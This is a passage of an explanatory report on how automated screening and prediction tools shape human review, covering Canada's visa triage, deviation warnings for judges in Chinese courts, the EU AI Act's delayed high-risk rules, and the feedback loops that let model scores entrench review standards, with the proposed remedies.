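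The British tool, by contrast, told officers that an application was high-risk. But a Canadian officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can still infer that the system probably didn't approve it. The system also changes the mix of applications that officers assess in full. Suppose officers would refuse 30 of every 100 applicants, and the system approves the eligibility of 40 who would all have succeeded. Officers then refuse 30 of the remaining 60. Their refusal rate in full assessments rises from 30% to 50% with no change in standards, and they may start to expect weak applications.

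The refusal rate for Canadian visitor visas rose from about 40% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, according to Canadian press reports. The rise is weak evidence about the system's effect, because the system had covered all overseas applications since 2022 and the government was trying to reduce the number of temporary residents at the time.

If past officers were biased against some group, the system would probably reproduce the bias by giving that group fewer automatic approvals. Its members would wait longer, and more of them would have an officer judge whether they will go home. Counting past approvals in an applicant's favor can also prolong the effect of a mistake, because someone wrongly refused once doesn't get that advantage next time.

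Canada has been more open about its system than Britain was. A 2019 government directive requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's possible effects and determines which safeguards it needs. IRCC released the one for this system on January 21, 2022, according to the Open Government Portal, three days before announcing the expansion. Because IRCC answers the questionnaire itself, the accompanying outside review by the National Research Council matters more. That review was done in 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything the directive does.

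A good quality check would be to give officers a random sample of applications that the system would have approved, without telling them which these were. Their decisions would show how often the system approves people whom officers would refuse, and would provide training data that the system had not influenced. Checking whether the officers themselves are right would require outcome data, such as how many visitors overstay.

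Critics are most concerned about how little applicants can find out. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a University of Toronto study that compared the impact assessment with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums. Applicants who have been refused or delayed often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case. People with problems are probably more likely to post, so the forums can't show how common such problems are, but they do show that applicants can remain unsure even when the assessment is published.

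Applicants also confuse the system with Chinook, a separate tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays application data to officers. The department says Chinook contains no AI, according to CIC News' *Minister Fraser clarifies how IRCC uses AI in application processing* (2023). In the 2023 case *Haghshenas v. Canada*, an applicant argued that Chinook had decided his work permit application, but the Federal Court found that a visa officer had. If judges look only at the officer's reasons, they are unlikely to examine how software sorted the file beforehand.

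### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further than most in using software to compare judges' decisions. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the courts put tens of millions of judgments online and began using automated analysis to monitor judges and make their decisions more uniform.

To produce a deviation warning, the software extracts features from the case file, such as the charge, the amount stolen and any earlier convictions. It then finds past cases with similar features and works out their usual outcome, which it can also suggest to the judge. If the judge's draft judgment differs from that outcome by more than a set amount, the software issues a warning. The courts in Suzhou, which adopted such a system early, said in 2017 that the warnings would help court presidents and division heads supervise judges.

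The judge can then change the draft or defend it. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2015, a court's president can ask judges to report on a case if their ruling may conflict with earlier judgments in similar cases. The president can't directly change the judges' decision, but can send the case to the adjudication committee, a group of senior judges whose decision is binding.

Accounts differ on what Chinese judges must do when they disagree with the software. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post*, drawing on an article by a court official, reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. But in December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI must not replace judges, that its output is only for reference and that users can stop using it at any time.

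The same opinion encourages deviation warnings, which it lists among tools for managing courts rather than tools for helping judges. Judges may therefore have little real freedom to ignore the software if the court's president also sees the warning.

There is a good case for some kind of warning. Suppose thieves in similar cases usually get 12 months in prison and a judge drafts a sentence of 24. The judge may be unusually harsh or may have overlooked something, and a colleague's second look could prevent an injustice. An unusually light sentence could also be a sign of bribery. Warnings about such cases can reduce noise and the effects of individual judges' habits.

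But the software measures only how far a sentence is from the usual one. Suppose judges generally give migrant workers 15 months for thefts that get local residents 12. If the software groups cases by a feature that is more common among migrants, such as having no fixed address, a judge who gives a migrant 12 months will depart from the pattern. The software may also miss a good reason for an unusual sentence if it isn't among the features the software extracts.

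Stern and colleagues add that the data are incomplete and that courts have often not tested the algorithms. They worry that the technology will weaken judges' authority, and see China as a warning to other countries where judges are already under political attack.

Other scholars think this criticism overlooks the purpose of the reforms. China's constitution protects the independence of courts as institutions, not of individual judges. Papagianneas's *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?* reviews the Chinese debate and finds that consistency and supervision are among its guiding ideas. In that view, greater control by senior judges is one of the benefits. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) argues more generally that Chinese and common-law courts use words such as "fairness" and "bias" to mean quite different things.

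That explains why the courts want the warnings, but not why a judge should follow the usual outcome. Common-law courts also value consistency and achieve it partly through precedent. A precedent comes with reasons, so a later judge can explain why they don't apply to a new case, whereas an average of past sentences gives the judge no reasoning to respond to. The warnings are easiest to defend if they go only to the judge, who can then correct a mistake without justifying every unusual decision to a superior. France, by contrast, bans profiles of named judges.

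### The EU's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act will regulate such systems within the EU. It classes AI as high-risk if authorities use it to help examine visa applications, courts use it to help apply the law to a case, or schools and universities use it to decide admissions. The Act makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as purely administrative work in courts.

These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted this year moved the date to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and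 that the amendment only postponed the problem. The delay leaves applicants without the act's protections for 16 months longer than planned.

Under the act as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them and recognize their own tendency to rely too much on the output. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, a problem close to the one JCWI alleged in Britain. Authorities must register high-risk systems in a database, but the public can't see the part that covers migration.

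Some influential systems may fall outside the act because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's system would probably count as AI if an EU country used it, since some of its rules come from machine learning. Britain's streaming tool might not have counted if staff set all its scores by hand. In university admissions, GRADE learned its weights from past decisions and would be high-risk, but the St George's program might fall outside the act because Franglen adjusted it by hand. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to both.

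## How predictions can fix review standards in place

Feedback loops like those the EU's AI Act addresses can fix a review standard in place for years without anyone deciding to keep it. This can happen in four ways. An institution may record as failures the applications that its model screened out, reviewers may adjust their judgments toward the model's scores, applicants may tailor their applications to the model, and many institutions may use similar models.

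*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on new data, the model can reach a stable point, where it is the best fit to data that it helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the model may never reach a stable point.

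At a stable point, retraining no longer changes the model, so the developers can't tell from their own data that it has altered anyone's decisions.

### Removed applications recorded as failures

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals that use an unfamiliar method, and its reviewers would rate 60 of them as weak. The model flags all 100. Checkers restore 30 at random, and reviewers rate 18 of those as weak. If the funder records the other 70 as weak too, much as the "la Caixa" Foundation plans to do, the next model will train on 100 examples with 88 labelled weak, even though the reviewers would have rated only 60 that way.

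If the funder trains its model only on the 30 reviewed proposals, it recovers the correct figure of 60%. But when checkers restore fewer proposals, it has less training data.

| Proposals restored | Share weak if removals count as weak | Share weak among reviewed proposals | Margin of error for the reviewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 60% | ±18 points |
| 20 | 92% | 60% | ±21 points |
| 10 | 96% | 60% | ±30 points |
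| 0 | 100% | Unknown | – |

The 60% figure also depends on the checkers restoring proposals at random. Real checkers try to pick the best ones, so a model trained only on their picks would overestimate how good the rest are.

Checkers may well restore fewer proposals as the model becomes more confident. Suppose the first model estimates that 40 of the 100 proposals are sound, and checkers restore three-quarters of that number, or 30. The next model estimates that only 12 are sound, so checkers restore 9. If the funder keeps recording removed proposals as weak, the estimated share of weak proposals rises from 60% to 88%, then 96%, then 99%.

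The cost of careful checking adds to this effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research concluding that the rarer an AI's errors become, the more an organization has to pay people to keep checking properly.

MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, has considered having its staff review fewer applications. Its screening tool gives each application a "passing probability" and sorts it into pass, fail or human review. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff rejected 59% to 73% of the applications sent to them, depending on the category, and that the organization could therefore adjust the cutoffs to reduce their workload. The tool seems reasonably good. Staff agreed with 70 of 80 automatic decisions in an audit, and only 3% of the applications sent for human review reached the semifinals. But staff had approved as many as 41% of that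 group at the screening stage, and if the tool rejected more of them automatically, nobody would notice an improvement in later ones.

The best-known analysis of such a loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models an officer who visits one of two districts each day. The more crimes the police have recorded in a district, the more likely the officer is to go there. If visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. In simulations based on data from Oakland, California, the busier of two districts should have received 57% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

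The loop arises because the program counts the crimes found in each district without adjusting for how often each was visited. A funder makes a similar mistake when it records unreviewed proposals as weak, because it counts the sound proposals it found without adjusting for how many it reviewed.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. In the simplest version of the model, each new training label is a weighted sum of a stable signal, such as an item's quality, and the current model's prediction:

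label = α · signal + β · prediction

If β is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to α/(1 − β) times the signal. The scale may be wrong, but the ranking is right, even if the predictions carry 90% of the weight and quality only 10%. In that case, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so a funder that retrained once a year would need 22 years to remove 90% of the initial error. Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions during training can speed up convergence.

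In a decision predictor, however, the signal would be whatever reviewers would decide without the model, which includes their shared bias and so may not match merit. In the retraining example, the funder's own rule becomes part of the signal. The share recorded as weak is 70% plus 0.3 times the previous estimate, so retraining converges to 70/(1 − 0.3), or 100%, an estimate that every unfamiliar proposal is weak. The ranking can also be wrong if the model influences some kinds of application more than others.

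### Reviewers who see the score

Showing reviewers a model's score can change the decisions used to train later models, even if every application gets a full review. Suppose reviewers who see no forecast approve 70% of one type of application and 30% of another. Seeing a forecast moves their approval rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%. A forecast of 70% is 20 points above 50%, so it raises approvals of the first type by 4 points, to 74%. The next model then predicts 74%, which raises approvals slightly more. With repeated retraining, the approval rate settles at 75% for the first type and 25% for the second.

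This is a version of an example that Perdomo and colleagues use to show that a stable model need not be the most accurate. Predicting 83% for the first type and 17% for the second gives the lowest average error here. Those forecasts overstate the difference, but they push reviewers further from an even split, which makes their decisions easier to predict. A developer who cared only about accuracy after release would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the difference.

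Experiments confirm that reviewers move toward scores they see. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 research proposals. After scoring a proposal independently, most reviewers saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. These reviewers changed their own score 47% of the time. Women changed their scores more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs less often than others.

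Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If they treat a model's forecasts the same way, an unduly low forecast will hurt a proposal more than an unduly high one helps it. Risky proposals would suffer most, because they tend to attract both very high and very low scores. But these reviewers thought the scores they saw came from colleagues, whose independent opinions are worth taking into account, and they might trust a model less or more.

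*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT Solve in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its reasons. Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who worked alone. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they also saw the reasons.

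A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI help screened better than the group without it, so moving toward an AI's recommendation can improve decisions. But when the AI gave reasons, screeners were more likely to follow its recommendations and their decisions were no better. There were also signs that the reasons led them to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential.

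Reviewers may not notice such effects. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in an AAAI conference trial that added AI-written reviews to the human ones. Most reviewers said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation, though a minority said they had. The two experiments are better evidence because they compare what reviewers did. Neither retrained a model on the changed decisions, so they test only one step of the loop.

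### Applicants who write for the score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people and a "Contestant" can then change their details at a cost. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children based on the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with unread books to help their children get in.

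The Jury can plan for this if it knows what the changes cost. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books usually succeed, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to any family. If the school requires 100 books, every family with more than 60 will buy the rest. If it requires 140, only families that already have about 100 will do so. The school again admits the right children, but many of their parents have to buy books that nobody reads. This solution fails if some families can afford more books than others.

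In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, the researchers' method beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong. They also proved that finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable when costs don't follow a simple pattern.

Authors can please an AI reviewer in several easy ways. *When AI reviews science* (2026) rewrote papers in more cautious language and found that two AI referees lowered their scores by 0.39 points on average. Labeling a paper as coming from a low-prestige source lowered its score by 0.72 points. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) gave a language model a paper and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without human help. Cosmetic changes were enough to raise AI reviewers' scores. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) adds that asking a model to anticipate criticism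 can alter a paper's claims, and that an AI evaluator can prefer the altered version even if the evidence for its claims is no better.

Writing to raise the predicted score can weaken a standard as well as entrench it. If nearly every author writes boldly, boldness does little to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, and a model retrained on decisions made independently of the score will give boldness less weight. But if reviewers follow the score, they will reject the remaining cautious papers for their caution, and the next model will learn the same penalty from those decisions.

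### Many institutions with similar models

An applicant rejected by one funder can usually try another. If an applicant has a 30% chance at each of five funders and they decide independently, the chance of at least one success is 83%. If all five use the same model and follow it, that chance falls to 30%. Even without AI, real funders fall somewhere between these two cases, because their reviewers share some biases.

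Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that using a shared model can lower the total quality of what institutions choose, even if the model is more accurate than each institution's own reviewers.

Suppose two foundations, in random order, each choose one project from a large pool that contains one excellent project. Each foundation's reviewers rank that project first 50% of the time, independently of the other foundation's reviewers. A model shared by both foundations ranks it first 60% of the time and second 13% of the time.

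| Who ranks the projects | Chance that one of the foundations funds the excellent project |
|---|---|
| Each foundation's own reviewers | 75% |
| The shared model | 73% |

The foundations are more likely to find the project if both rely on independent reviewers than if both use the model, even though the model is better at finding it than either group of reviewers. But neither foundation has a reason to give up the model, because using it raises that foundation's own chance of funding the project whatever the other does. If the other uses the model, the chance is about 36.5% with the model and 35% without. If the other relies on reviewers, the chances are 45% and 37.5%.

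The loss is small in this example, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That result concerns the total across all employers and does not measure the harm to someone whom every employer rejects.

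In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. On 8,015 papers, average human scores predicted the final decision better than average AI scores did (AUC of 0.82 versus 0.71), though this comparison favors people because the human scores helped determine the decisions.

Regulators that use similar models also lose a source of evidence about mistakes. If every regulator had followed the same forecast on thalidomide, no one could have compared countries to see who was right.

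### Telling a loop from consistency

Stable standards are often desirable. A drug company plans its trials years before it applies, which is hard if the regulator's requirements keep changing. Equally good proposals should have the same chance of approval whatever year they are submitted. Reviewers may also keep rejecting a certain kind of proposal because it is weak. So if a model makes the same predictions year after year, that doesn't prove there is a feedback loop.

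Predictions are holding a standard in place if reviewers would reach different verdicts without the model. In the retraining example, the funder's records show 88% of the proposals as weak, but reviewers who knew nothing of the model would rate 60% as weak. A funder can find this gap by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to reviewers without telling them which proposals were flagged. If the reviewers' ratings match the model's estimate, they still hold the standard, though it could be a shared bias.

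An institution could measure the effect of displaying a score by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. If both halves approve the same applications at the same rate, displaying the score isn't affecting their decisions.

Hardt offers a test that needs only three successive models. In the retraining example, their estimates are 60%, 88% and 96.4%. The second change is 0.3 times the first, which correctly gives the strength of the feedback. But the calculation assumes nothing else changes. If new guidelines made reviewers stricter over the same period, the estimates could follow much the same pattern.

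### Evidence for the remedies

Sending a random share of flagged applications to full review works well only if the funder also stops recording the rest as weak. If the funder sent a random 10% of the unfamiliar proposals to reviewers but still counted the ones it removed as failures, the estimate in the retraining example would settle at about 95% instead of 100%. Ensign and colleagues tested a correction that discards more of the records from places the police visit often. In their simulations, patrols then stayed close to the correct shares. Theory and simulations provide good evidence for this remedy, but none has come from a working review system.

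Reviewing a random sample is also a slow way to find rare successes. In the "la Caixa" trial, one of 116 flagged proposals won funding. At that rate, a funder that fully reviewed 12 flagged proposals a year would find a winner about once a decade. It would learn much faster from the reviewers' scores than from which proposals won funding.

Training on old labels can also prolong the original model's influence. Suppose a tenth of each year's labels come from independent judgments and the rest repeat the model's predictions. By Hardt's formulas, the original model's influence halves in about seven rounds if the funder trains only on the newest labels, but takes more than a thousand rounds to halve if the funder keeps all the old ones.

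Another remedy is to hide the score until reviewers have recorded their own. Teplitskiy and colleagues did this and based awards only on the first scores, so that the experiment would not affect the awards. An institution could use reviewers' first scores as training labels and still let reviewers revise them before the final decision. That would keep some of the benefit that AI help brought at MIT Solve. Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment shows that scores seen later change reviewers' opinions, but nobody has tested how much hiding scores slows a feedback loop. Hiding scores also can't help applications that the model removes before reviewers see them.

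Training models on outcomes, such as citations to patents and papers, keeps drift in reviewers' standards out of the training data. It doesn't solve the selective labels problem, which is that outcomes are observed only for submissions that reviewers approve. Rejected papers that are published elsewhere are a partial exception, because their citations can still be counted.

The evidence is most detailed for deliberate exploration. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used 88,666 job applications to a large US company that rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés. It compared the company's recruiters with two programs that chose whom to interview. Both programs learned from which interviewed applicants the company went on to hire. The standard program chose applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring program added a bonus for uncertainty,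 so of two applicants with the same estimate, it favored the one whose estimate was less certain.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share later hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard program | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring program | 27% | 24.3% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The exploring program produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also increased the Black and Hispanic share when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from it.

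The company never used either program. The researchers worked from old records, so they too faced selective labels. They estimated the missing hiring rates from similar applicants who had been interviewed, and checked the result using differences in leniency between randomly assigned recruiters, much as in the New York bail study. They could update the programs only with applicants the recruiters had interviewed, which limited how much the exploring program could learn.

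Whether someone was hired records the interviewers' decision, so both programs would learn any bias the interviewers share. Li and colleagues had job performance ratings for only a few of the people hired, and these weakly supported the idea that the programs chose better workers.

The 2020 working-paper version of *Hiring as Exploration* contains the most relevant test for a fixed standard. It simulated changes in applicants' chances of being hired, and programs that explored learned about the changes more effectively than programs that did not. A grant program could likewise send unfamiliar proposals to reviewers because its estimates for them are uncertain, whereas the "la Caixa" models may flag a proposal partly because it is unfamiliar.

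### Whether anyone has measured a full loop

Nobody appears to have measured a full feedback loop in a deployed review system. That would require showing that a model's scores changed decisions, that those decisions changed the next model, and that the new model changed decisions again. The experiments with reviewers cover only the first step, and nobody measured that step in the British visa case.

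The "la Caixa" Foundation's published figures show no sign of a strengthening loop. Its models flagged 21% of proposals in 2022 and 17% in 2025, while the share of flagged proposals that checkers restored rose from 26% to 38%. A strengthening loop would tend to raise the first figure and lower the second. But the applicants may have changed, the foundation can adjust its cutoffs, and the totals could hide a growing penalty on one kind of proposal. The foundation could check for such a penalty by keeping some fully reviewed proposals out of training and scoring them with each year's new model.
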